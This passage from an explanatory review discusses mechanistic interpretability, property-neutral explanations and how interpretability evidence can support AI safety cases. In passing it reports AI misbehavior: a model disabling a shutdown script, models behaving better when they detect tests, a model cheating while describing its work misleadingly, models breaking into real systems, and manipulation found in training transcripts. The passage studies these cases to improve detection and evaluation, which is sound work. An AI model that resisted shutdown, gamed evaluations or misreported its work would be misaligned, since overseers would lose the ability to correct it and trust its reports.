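ARC's most developed result concerns networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a particular network when its inputs follow a normal distribution. In the simplest case, a single neuron computes ReLU(x) for a standard normal x. Its average output can be calculated without sampling and is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

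For a larger network, their method tracks the distribution's cumulants from layer to layer. These include each neuron's mean, the covariances between neurons, and higher-order measures of how far the distribution is from normal. Tracking cumulants of a higher order K takes more computation but gives a more accurate estimate. The squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the layer width n grows.

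Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth and sufficiently small error, the method needs a factor of n fewer operations than sampling. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. With layers of 256 neurons, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better for four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling at the highest order tested.

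The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues gave it about as much computation as it takes to sample 5,695 inputs. Its relative error was below 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000, which a sample of that size would almost always miss.

This guarantee is about the average error over random weights, so it doesn't cover every network and doesn't apply to trained ones. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because training makes the weights less random. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve the algorithms for random networks.

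### What has worked on trained networks

An explanation is supposed to describe the structure a network gains from training. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks released in 2026, shows how difficult this still is. One family of these networks finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

The smallest network ARC discusses has 10 parameters and compares two numbers. ARC worked out how the network's output depends on the inputs in each of six regions, and used this to estimate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. An estimate that precise would take tens of thousands of samples to get by sampling alone. A 32-parameter version handles three numbers, and ARC believes it more or less fully understands that network too.

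The next network that ARC studied has 432 parameters and handles ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC found that five of its 16 neurons track the largest number seen so far, or the largest when one number is left out. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have denser connections that ARC couldn't explain. By the usual standards of circuit research, this partial explanation might well count as a success, but ARC couldn't use it to estimate the network's accuracy as well as sampling does.

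The size of network that researchers can handle depends heavily on what they want to establish. Anani and colleagues can certify the stability of circuits in GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. Wu and colleagues use networks with four hidden layers and about 330,000 random weights. Hadad and colleagues can prove that circuits match small image classifiers near chosen images. The compact proofs cover every input, but for a network that has 8,300 parameters and takes only four numbers as input.

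The main obstacle for ARC's approach is extending it from random networks to trained ones. A researcher at ARC wrote in 2026 that ARC did not yet fully understand any nontrivial case of using a network's structure to improve an estimate. ARC hopes to record structure as it forms during training, because that structure could in principle be hidden in a finished network. ARC has also spent little time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, which follow no known formula.

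In *returning to arc*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes that nobody can yet predict from GPT-5.6's internal workings how often it will solve even simple, randomly generated math problems. He thinks such behavior very likely has an explanation. The plan also requires that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the model, and he gives that less than even odds.

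## Can one explanation serve properties nobody named in advance?

ARC wants a single explanation of a network to help with many randomly chosen questions about it. This is close to asking for a property-neutral explanation, and philosophers had reasons to doubt that such explanations exist long before language models existed. Since late 2025, interpretability researchers have also disagreed openly about whether to look for them.

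### Every mechanism is a mechanism of something

Philosophers of science usually define a mechanism by what it does. In *Rethinking Mechanistic Explanation* (2002), Glennan treats a mechanism as a complex system whose parts interact to produce a particular behavior. Philosophers sometimes call the principle that every mechanism is the mechanism of some phenomenon "Glennan's Law". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), the phenomenon also sets the mechanism's boundaries, because a part belongs to the mechanism only if it is relevant to the phenomenon.

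One of the encyclopedia's examples is the greenhouse effect. Its parts include the Sun, the Earth and the gases that absorb infrared radiation. To explain the tides, we would keep the Sun and the Earth, drop the gases and add the Moon. We would also care about the Sun's gravity rather than its light.

Carl Craver proposed a test for whether a part is relevant to a phenomenon. The part must lie inside the system, some intervention on the part must change the phenomenon, and some intervention on the phenomenon must change the part. The name mover heads in GPT-2 Small seem to pass. Ablating them affects whether the model prefers "Mary", and giving the model a different kind of sentence affects what they attend to. Critics point out that nobody can change what a whole system does without also changing its parts, so the last condition doesn't describe a clean experiment. Many of them regard the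 test as a source of evidence for relevance rather than a definition of it.

On this view, "the mechanism of GPT-2 Small" needs a behavior to complete it, as "the distance from Paris" needs a destination. Mechanisms can still be real, and a biologist who describes how cells make proteins means that the parts exist and do these things. In 1996, Glennan even required that researchers could in principle remove a part from its mechanism and study its properties elsewhere. The encyclopedia suggests that this is too strict for some short-lived parts in biochemistry. If attention heads met the requirement, though, researchers could describe each head once and use the description to explain many behaviors, and only the list of relevant heads would depend on the behavior.

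### Why Mary, and not John?

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The same words can express different questions in different contexts, so they can need different answers.

He illustrates this with a story about a guest who asks why a tower has such a long shadow. His host answers that the shadow's length follows from the tower's height, and that he built it 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old that year. A housemaid tells the guest that the host had killed a woman he loved, and that he made the tower high enough for its shadow to cover the terrace where he first declared his love. Her story reverses the host's explanation, because the shadow he wanted now explains the tower's height.

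The context also supplies a contrast class, the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, someone who asks why an electrical conductor is bent may want to know why it is bent now when it was straight before, or why it is bent when another conductor is straight.

Questions about language models also involve contrasts. If we ask why GPT-2 Small gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", the heads that detect the repeated name are a large part of the answer. If we ask why it gives "Mary" a higher probability than "the", we need to know what makes the model produce a name at all. The circuit from the IOI study explains only the first difference, because of how the other heads were ablated.

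The same encyclopedia entry distinguishes two claims. Almost everyone accepts that our interests determine what we want to explain. It is far more controversial to claim that they also determine whether a given account explains a fact once the fact is fully specified. On the entry's reading, van Fraassen makes this stronger claim. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that without limits on what counts as relevant, his theory allows anything to explain anything. If he adds limits, he has to accept that theories can have an objective virtue besides fitting the observations, which he doesn't want to do.

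For neural networks, the relativist can defend only the weaker claim. Once a researcher has filled in a claim's index, whether replacing a head's activation changes the output by the stated amount doesn't depend on anyone's interests. The philosophical arguments therefore show that what belongs in an explanation depends on the question. They don't rule out a single collection of true descriptions that could answer many questions, including some nobody has asked yet.

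### The pragmatic case

Some researchers prefer property-relative explanations for practical reasons. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025) announced that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now pick a proxy task, an objective test on current models that tracks progress toward a larger safety goal, and try the simplest methods first, including methods that ignore the model's internals.

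Their experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. The team spent much of 2024 on these tools and often judged them by how accurately the features reconstructed the activations. This measure is not tied to any particular behavior, but nobody knew how small the error had to be, or what a smaller error would allow anyone to do. The team learned more from tests on specific tasks. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on a few of these features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false.

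In another of their cases, the researchers didn't need to identify a mechanism, such as which attention heads were involved. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems in a test environment and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This was a good answer to a question about one behavior in one setting.

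Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it identifies structure that matters beyond the proxy. Several internal explanations may fit the proxy equally well but differ on the real goal, so the evidence has to rule out those that would fail. In an example from Google DeepMind that illustrates this problem, a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. The team therefore recommends testing on different data and looking for ways the proxy could differ from the goal.

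Following this advice means accepting part of the objection. A pragmatist needs an explanation that works for at least two properties, the proxy and the goal, though not for every property. She can't check the goal directly, since it usually concerns future models.

### Dangers nobody thought to check

Leo Gao (2025), an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, makes the opposing case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends the aim of fully understanding how networks work. He compares current methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture may be misleading. A programmer who switches to a real debugger often discovers several wrong assumptions at once, including some she didn't know she was making. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from today's, so he wants knowledge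 that will still apply to them. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

A related argument is that an explanation built to check one property leaves out whatever that check doesn't need, which may include details that would reveal a danger nobody has thought of. For example, when engineers checked a multiplier using remainders, they couldn't see whether it always signaled an overflow.

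Google DeepMind describes a case that supports this argument. In 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted from the model's activations a direction associated with being evaluated, the rate rose to about 8%. The tests had correctly measured how the model behaved when it could tell it was being tested, but not how it behaved otherwise.

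The pragmatists also claim this case as a success, with some justification, because the researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model and found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts. But they weren't working toward a predefined task. According to Google DeepMind, the project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use.

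The 8% also calls for some caution because it comes from an altered model. Several other directions removed every written sign that the model knew it was in a test, but didn't make blackmail more likely. Researchers who checked only for written signs could not have distinguished these directions from the one that increased blackmail. Google DeepMind considers it a core difficulty to show that such a change in behavior comes from reduced awareness of the test rather than a side effect of the intervention.

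An explanation, even a property-neutral one, can rule out unknown dangers only if it is complete or comes with a proof about the parts it omits. One reader replied to Gao that nobody could hold enough detail in mind to answer arbitrary questions about a model. Looking up the relevant details for each question would be easier, but to be certain of the answer, a researcher would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. Current explanations are far from complete. Gao writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding researchers can think of.

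An incomplete explanation can reveal a danger, though it can't rule one out. Researchers using sparse autoencoders to study false answers found features that were active when a model recognized a person or thing. Changing these features could make the model invent facts about unknown names or reply "I don't know" to easy questions. The researchers had not been looking for a recognition mechanism, and such discoveries are the best practical reason to study properties beyond those on a list.

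A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues more broadly that researchers who insist on a planned use for every project may miss their field's most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what people would do with their theories. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller, more predictable steps. Neither claim shows that compact theories of neural networks exist.

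### Progress toward neutral circuits

Gao's most concrete evidence comes from his team's work on circuit sparsity, in which they train new models with very few connections. The IOI circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. In the sparse models, the team can explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons.

The ablation also depends less on the task. Gao's team averages activations over all the pretraining data instead of over sentences like those in the task, so the replacement values stay the same whichever behavior they study. In terms of the index, part of the permitted interventions no longer changes with the target property.

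The team still has to choose a behavior before isolating a circuit. Randomly selected neurons and connections elsewhere in the sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits. The models are also specially trained, though Gao guesses that his team could extend the method to existing ones.

### Many exact explanations instead of one

Another option is to build a collection of partial explanations instead of a single one. Each would match the model exactly on a limited set of inputs and under a stated set of interventions. A verifier could search each set for counterexamples, such as an input that produces the behavior when the supposed mechanism is inactive. Similarly, software engineers can prove that a particular routine never writes outside its own memory, even though they can't prove that a web browser will never crash.

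If a partial explanation matches the model's entire output on some set of inputs, anyone can use it to check any property of the output on those inputs. The explanation would then be relative to the set of inputs rather than to the property being checked.

A mathematician who commented on Gao's post asked whether local explanations might cover all the relevant data even if no global explanation existed. Part of the answer is easy for ReLU networks, because they compute a single linear function as long as no neuron switches on or off. For instance, a network that computes |x| computes x when the input is positive and −x when it is negative. These two exact local explanations cover every input, although "the distance from zero" is shorter than the two together and easier to use.

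Even the small collision-avoidance networks have far too many combinations of on and off neurons to list, so an exact collection of this kind may exist but be too large to use. Researchers would need pieces that each cover far more inputs, and nobody has shown that large language models have them. A collection also offers no protection on inputs outside every piece, where an unexpected danger is most likely to appear.

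### Do attention heads keep their roles?

Experiments can partly answer whether descriptions of parts can be reused. In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Philip Quirke tested attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on five kinds of task: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates, and clock times. For each model and kind of task, Quirke looked for up to five heads whose removal hurt performance on that task much more than on the others.

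Researchers often assign a role to an attention head after three kinds of test. They check whether the model needs the head, whether they can read information about the task from its activations, and whether restoring those activations after an ablation also restores the model's performance. Quirke added a fourth test, which moves the activations into a different prompt. If a head carries the instruction to add, then moving its activations from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

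The table shows the results for clock-time problems in the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Damage means a fall in the log-probability of the right answer.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Set the five selected heads to zero | Damage of 1.875 on clock-time prompts and at most 0.486 on other kinds |
| Read the kind of task from the selected heads' activations | 77% to 91% accuracy across the sets of heads selected in this model |
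| Restore the leading head's own activations while the model reads the prompt | Repairs 82% of the damage |
| Move the leading head's activations from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt | Raises the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209 |

The activations in the last result evidently carried a good deal of general information about the source prompt, and nothing in the result was specific to addition. The source prompt's answer rose by 1.209, which made it more than three times as likely, but it rose even more, by 1.338, in Quirke's control, where both prompts asked for the same computation.

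Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads that passed the first three tests in this way, and all eight failed the fourth. Three had broad effects like the one above. The other five changed the score of the source prompt's answer by between −0.21 and +0.001, so they either barely affected it or pushed it in the wrong direction.

To test whether the method could move a computation from one prompt to another at all, Quirke used function vectors, which are directions that earlier researchers had extracted from prompts containing worked examples of a task. Adding one to a Qwen prompt that didn't specify the task raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80%. When the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task, the rate stayed at zero. The method can therefore supply a missing instruction, but it hasn't been shown to override an existing one in a real model, which is what the heads had to do.

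Quirke also trained three copies of a tiny transformer to add and subtract. Only one clearly stored the choice of operation in a compact form. In that copy, the intervention switched the operation 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. So an intervention can overrule an instruction, at least in a toy model.

A final experiment used two-step problems such as (a + b) × c. Qwen's activations clearly showed whether the inner operation was addition or subtraction. Quirke added the direction that separated the two, but the model's answer never switched to the other operation in 32 attempts each way. The true rate of switching is therefore probably below 11%. The result is weaker for one of the two switches because the intervention barely affected the model in that case.

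These results show that a head can pass three standard tests without carrying the computation that a researcher might name it after. They don't show that the models have no reusable representation of addition, because the full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 prompts for each kind of task, and didn't examine MLPs.

They also allow more modest property-neutral descriptions. For example, the output of the induction heads in the IOI circuit carries the position of a name. Moving that output to another sentence could easily fail, because the position might mean nothing there, but the description of how the heads attend would still be correct. Descriptions of what a part does may therefore be more reusable than descriptions of what its activations mean.

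Evidence on whole circuits is just as mixed. The circuits for variants of IOI rarely worked on each other's prompts, but some of the copying circuits also worked on other words. Quirke reports that Opiełka and colleagues (2026) found that the heads that cause a behavior are largely different from the heads that represent a concept in the same way across contexts. If this is common, researchers who select heads by ablation will tend to miss the heads most likely to be reusable.

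### Reuse, with a new check each time

Given this evidence, the most reasonable default is the middle position, that researchers can reuse an explanation but have to check it again for each new property.

The property in the earlier example was whether GPT-2 Small ever completes an IOI sentence with a name that isn't in the text. If the name movers copy names from the text, they can't be the source of an absent name such as "Susan". Ablating them should lower the logits of "Mary" and "John" and leave the logit of "Susan" about the same. This prediction follows from the old explanation, concerns a new property, and takes only a few runs to test. If it fails, the description of the heads may be wrong, or other heads may have compensated for the ablation. If it holds, researchers know to look elsewhere for the source of absent names, but they still don't know whether the model ever produces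 one.

The middle position may be too strict in requiring a separate check for every property. In program verification, one check can show that an abstraction preserves a whole class of properties. Joshi and colleagues propose something similar for features in language models, where different uses require different amounts of precision. Classifying inputs into two groups requires knowing the features only up to a change of coordinates that keeps the groups separable by a flat boundary. Steering a model may require keeping each block of related features separate from other concepts. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires every feature to be separate. A researcher who has shown that every feature is separate can use the same features for classification and steering.

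The middle position, however, helps less with unknown failures than it may seem to. Reusable explanations help with properties that were missing from the original study but have been named by the time someone needs to check them. But if nobody ever thinks of a property, nobody checks it, and a rule about checking each new property has no effect.

### What would count as evidence?

Testing an explanation on the behavior it was built for can't show that it is property-neutral. Geiger, Harding and Icard follow a tradition in which explaining something means being able to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. A fair test would therefore include many such questions that the people who built the explanation couldn't prepare for.

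The authors would publish a final version of the explanation. Other people would then choose the properties, inputs and interventions, and the authors would have to predict the results without running the model. A second group would predict the same results with equal time and computing power but without the explanation. If the authors did no better than the second group, the explanation didn't help, even if its descriptions were accurate. The test would also need controls like Quirke's, because an intervention that changes many things at once can appear to confirm almost any prediction.

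A game described by Google DeepMind already has some of these features. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked researchers who didn't know the goal to find it. The researchers couldn't build their explanation around the right property because discovering it was the task. But they knew there was something to find, and the organizers had planted it. A goal that arises by accident in ordinary training might be harder to recognize.

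Similar standards apply to individual features. For example, a direction might make a model more polite. To show that this direction is a stable, reusable variable, Joshi and colleagues would want it to work on different kinds of data and affect only politeness. Ideally, the effects of changing it would also combine predictably with the model's other computations.

Even a long record of success would show only that an explanation is neutral among the kinds of questions the outsiders knew how to ask. Two explanations of a network may agree on every question asked so far and disagree as soon as someone invents a new kind of intervention. Joshi and colleagues compare the researcher to someone holding two iron filings that look and weigh the same, who needs a magnet to discover that one of them is magnetized.

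## What may a safety argument conclude from a property-relative explanation?

A company has to decide whether to release a model using explanations that someone has checked for only some properties, on some inputs and with some error. It can't wait until researchers have asked every possible question about the model.

In fields such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers justify decisions like this with a safety case, which consists of a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use, the evidence for that claim, and an argument connecting the two. People tend to leave out the argument. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. The score is the evidence and "safer" is the claim. The argument would have to show that a better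 score on those tests means less harm in use.

A safety argument based on a mechanistic explanation requires two inferences, one from a simplified model to the full model and another from the full model under test to the same model in use. Arithmetic can support much of the first inference.

### Margins

Suppose the target property is that a network's output never exceeds 1. If a verifier proves this for an over-approximation of the network, the proof also holds for the network itself on the whole input domain, with no need for a safety margin.

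A circuit can be wrong in either direction, so it does need a margin. Let M(x) be the model's output, C(x) the circuit's output and t the limit. Suppose someone has proved that the two outputs never differ by more than δ on the domain. If the circuit never exceeds t − δ, then

M(x) ≤ C(x) + δ ≤ (t − δ) + δ = t

With t = 1 and δ = 0.2, the circuit has to stay at or below 0.8 to guarantee the property. If its maximum is 0.7, the model's output is at most 0.9 and the property holds. If its maximum is 0.9, the model's maximum could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.1, so the property may fail even though the circuit never exceeds 1. A circuit output above 1.2 would show that the property fails, because the model would then exceed 1 on the same input.

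The possible error doubles when we compare two outputs. If the circuit matches each of the model's logits to within 0.2, the difference between two of its logits can be off by up to 0.4. The circuit's logit for "Mary" must therefore exceed its logit for "John" by more than 0.4 before we know that the model also ranks "Mary" higher.

The δ in this argument is the largest error on the domain, and an average error can't replace it. The earlier network computes 3x for x between 0 and 1, and the circuit computes 2x + 0.5. The circuit's maximum is 2.5 and its largest error is 0.5, which gives a limit of 3 for the network, its actual maximum. If the inputs are spread evenly, the average error is only 0.25. Adding the average error instead would give a limit of 2.75, which the network exceeds for every x above about 0.92.

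The average error limits how common large errors can be. If the average error is 0.01, the error can reach 0.2 on at most 5% of inputs, since a larger share would push the average above 0.01. So if the circuit never exceeds 0.8, the model stays at or below 1 on at least 95% of inputs. This conclusion is weaker because it gives a rate for one distribution of inputs and allows exceptions.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

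Researchers can also estimate a rate directly. Suppose they draw 3,000 inputs independently and the circuit's output matches the model's every time. If the true rate of disagreement were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. They can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. Asiaee notes that such exact calculations are available when each test either passes or fails. With 3,000 tests, the general formula used to get the earlier figure of 738 would only give a margin of about 2.5 percentage points.

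A rate of 0.1% allows about 1,000 disagreements in a million uses. The true number may be zero, but the tests don't show that. To lower the limit to one in a million, researchers would need about three million tests with no disagreements.

If someone has also proved that the circuit has the target property on every input, the model can violate the property only where it disagrees with the circuit, which happens in at most 0.1% of cases. But the researchers had to run the model in every test to measure this disagreement, so they could have checked the property on the model's own outputs and obtained the same limit without a circuit.

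If the tests compared complete outputs, the 0.1% limit applies to every property that anyone can prove for the circuit, including properties chosen after testing. This is a modest form of the reuse that property-neutral explanations are meant to allow. The circuit must be simple enough to prove things about, and the limit applies only to the distribution that the test inputs came from.

### Adding claims together

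Safety cases usually need more than one property, and proofs can be combined without loss. If engineers prove one property of a network for inputs from 0 to 1 and another for inputs from 0.5 to 2, both hold from 0.5 to 1. If they prove the same property on both ranges, it holds from 0 to 2.

Failure rates add up across properties. If each of 20 properties fails in at most 0.1% of uses, up to 2% of uses may involve a failure, because the properties may all fail in different uses. Each 0.1% limit also has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so with 20 independent sets of tests, the chance that at least one limit is wrong can be as high as 64%. To be 95% confident in all 20 limits, the engineers need 99.75% confidence in each, which takes about 6,000 clean tests per property instead of 3,000.

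They can mostly avoid this by checking all 20 properties on the same inputs and counting a test as clean only if every property holds. Then 3,000 clean tests give an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate at which at least one property fails. They can't do this when they assemble a safety case from 20 separate studies, because each study used its own prompts.

Tolerances also add up. If a circuit is always within 0.2 of a model, and a simple algorithm is always within 0.1 of the circuit, the algorithm may differ from the model by up to 0.3. An explanation that simplifies a model in several steps needs a margin that covers the combined error of all the steps.

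### What evidence about refusal supports

Many safety claims are about causes rather than limits on an output, such as the claim that a model refuses harmful requests because of some internal state. Joshi and colleagues sort the evidence for such claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactuals, and apply all three to the refusal example mentioned earlier.

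| Kind of evidence | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
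| Counterfactual | On one prompt that got past the model's refusal, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused refusal on this prompt | The same change works on other prompts |

An association between certain activations and refusal is weak evidence that the activations cause the refusal, because an earlier layer may affect both. For example, that layer might detect that a prompt mentions weapons, which could change the activations and separately make the model refuse. Some safety measures need only an association, though. A monitor that raises an alarm when the model is about to comply with a harmful request only has to predict correctly, so the activations it reads don't have to cause anything, as long as the association still holds when the monitor is in use.

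Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, partly because researchers have to specify what stays fixed. For a single prompt, neural networks are easier to study than patients or economies. As Asiaee points out, a network's activations and output are fully determined once the input and the intervention are fixed. An investigator can rerun the same jailbreak, change one activation and see whether the model now refuses. That can help explain a past incident. But a safety case is mostly about prompts nobody has sent yet, and a result on one prompt is weaker evidence about those than an average over many prompts.

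The earlier finding that about half of 186 published claims could be read as exceeding their evidence depends on where each verb belongs in this scheme. The annotators were language models, and the main one, Claude Opus 4.5, put the share at 53.5% with human oversight and 41.9% with a single fixed prompt. The paper's instructions for annotators count "encodes" among the strongest claims, but its checklist for researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a statement of association. A safety reviewer who reads that a model "encodes" refusal at some layer should ignore the verb and find out which experiment supports the sentence.

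### Audits and disclosure

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to state the assumptions an experiment needs to single out the cause they claim. They list three for the IOI circuit: the circuit includes every path by which the model finds the indirect object, patching does not switch on parallel circuits, and the logit difference captures the behavior of interest. A circuit can have a high faithfulness score even if all three are false.

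Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers, including the IOI study, and found that none had a section on such assumptions. Six papers discussed some assumptions in passing. None tested whether an assumption was false, though three examined how sensitive their results were. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions separately, and three more did so in part. The other two did not, and both were mainly about how interpretability methods fail.

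One person coded the ten papers, which were not a random sample, so the audit can't show how common the problem is. A second audit with two coders covered 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which can hardly show whether a paper has such a section. They also often disagreed, and depending on how the disagreements were resolved, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers substituted a score for a statement of assumptions.

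The case for disclosure doesn't depend much on these counts. Lin and Liu propose that authors do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

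Authors who don't want to do this can avoid causal language, which would already help a safety reviewer. Lin and Liu acknowledge the proposal's weak point, which is that authors may fill in such sections with standard phrases. A paper could also meet all five requirements without stating which inputs its claim covers, so a reviewer would still need the rest of the index. The checklist from Joshi and colleagues comes closer to providing it, since it has entries for the quantity measured, the alternatives not ruled out and the conditions the authors varied.

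A paper can't disclose what other people discover after it is published. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Until the third study appeared, anyone who relied on either of the first two would have had a partly wrong account and no warning.

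Lan and colleagues therefore propose a public platform for replications, negative results and criticism, with guidelines that develop from these. They also want a system that tracks the experiments, assumptions and other claims that each claim depends on. This would be particularly useful for safety cases. If a later study overturned a finding about one attention head, a company could look up which of its arguments relied on that finding. They also suggest running every method on a random model to confirm that its score drops, which would have exposed the alignment maps that got perfect scores on untrained models. They warn that a study can pass a checklist and still give a false impression of rigor.

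### "Does not deceive" is not yet a target property

There is no agreed way to turn "the model does not deceive its users" into a description of unsafe outputs that a verifier could check. A false sentence is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false, so the output alone can't show whether the model is deceiving anyone. A formal statement would have to mention the model's internal states, and someone would have to decide which activations count as knowing something, which is again the problem of choosing an alignment map.

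Researchers might use a "deception feature" instead. Joshi and colleagues ask whether the model really represents such a feature or whether it is a useful fiction for predicting and steering the model. The difference matters for a safety case. A verifier could in principle prove that the feature stays below some threshold on a whole domain, but this would rule out deception only if every case of deception activates the feature, which no proof about the feature can establish.

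Engineers can also check something narrower. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks where a model could cheat. The grading system marked some solutions as cheating, and peralice at first suspected grading errors because the model's descriptions of its work looked honest. peralice then found that the descriptions gave numbers slightly different from those in the code, and that the differences changed what the solution did. Checking the precise property "every number in the description matches the code" would catch this, but not a misleading description in which every number is correct. A safety case could list many such properties, but it would still need an argument that together they cover what people mean by deception.

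### Leaving the tested domain

Even a precise property may hold only where someone tested it. A limit on the failure rate can be extended to new conditions if they aren't too different from the tests. If no kind of input is more than ten times as common in use as it was in the tests, the failure rate can be at most ten times as high, so a limit of 0.1% becomes 1%. But the tests put no limit on the failure rate if people send inputs that the tests could never have included, such as a jailbreak that someone finds and then sends a thousand times.

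Testing and use may also differ in how the model interprets its situation. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models at OpenAI behaved in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. The tests were long tasks in which a model met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects.

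In this case the tests were too pessimistic, which is the safer error. But peralice found that tests could be too optimistic on one task where Fable 5.2 sometimes cheated. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced the model's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced the older Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a single environment. Still, a reviewer can't correct test results by assuming that models always behave better, or always worse, when nobody is testing them.

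Developers are sometimes wrong about which domain they covered. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for incidents in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident when it searched those.

A claim may also depend on instructions used only in the developer's own product. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that updates to the system prompt on claude.ai, the instructions placed before each conversation there, largely dealt with some safety issues. An argument that relies on this fix covers conversations on claude.ai, but it doesn't automatically cover another company's product that uses the same model with different instructions.

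Retraining changes the model itself. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 on an early snapshot and on observations from September 23, more than six weeks before the model's release. Its conclusions are about that snapshot, so applying them to the released model requires an argument that later training didn't change anything relevant. The margin rule would work here too. If the new model's output is always within 0.1 of the old one's, and the old one never exceeds 0.9, the new one never exceeds 1. But nobody can yet prove such a bound for two versions of a large language model.

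### How developers use interpretability

Developers publish system cards, which are technical reports on how they built and tested a model. Outside organizations have begun to review these reports as well as the models. For example, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they are.

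In its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with several interpretability methods as practical tools, including sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs (which trace how features influence one another and the output), and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). None of these provides a proved bound of the kind described above.

*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes several kinds of evidence. An automated system flagged training transcripts in which a feature was unusually active, which revealed episodes of strategic manipulation and bypassed security. Steering the model with directions of positive emotional tone made destructive actions more common, and steering with negative ones made them less common. Researchers also trained an earlier version of the model to describe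 activations in words. It sometimes invents things, so they treated a concept as well supported if it came up consistently at several positions in the text. This helps against random errors, but a model with a fixed bias would make the same mistake at every position.

The flagged transcripts are the most convincing of these results, even though they only involve association, because people can read them and see what the model did. One confirmed episode shows that the model sometimes manipulates, even if the feature's description is wrong. But no number of unflagged transcripts would show that it never does.

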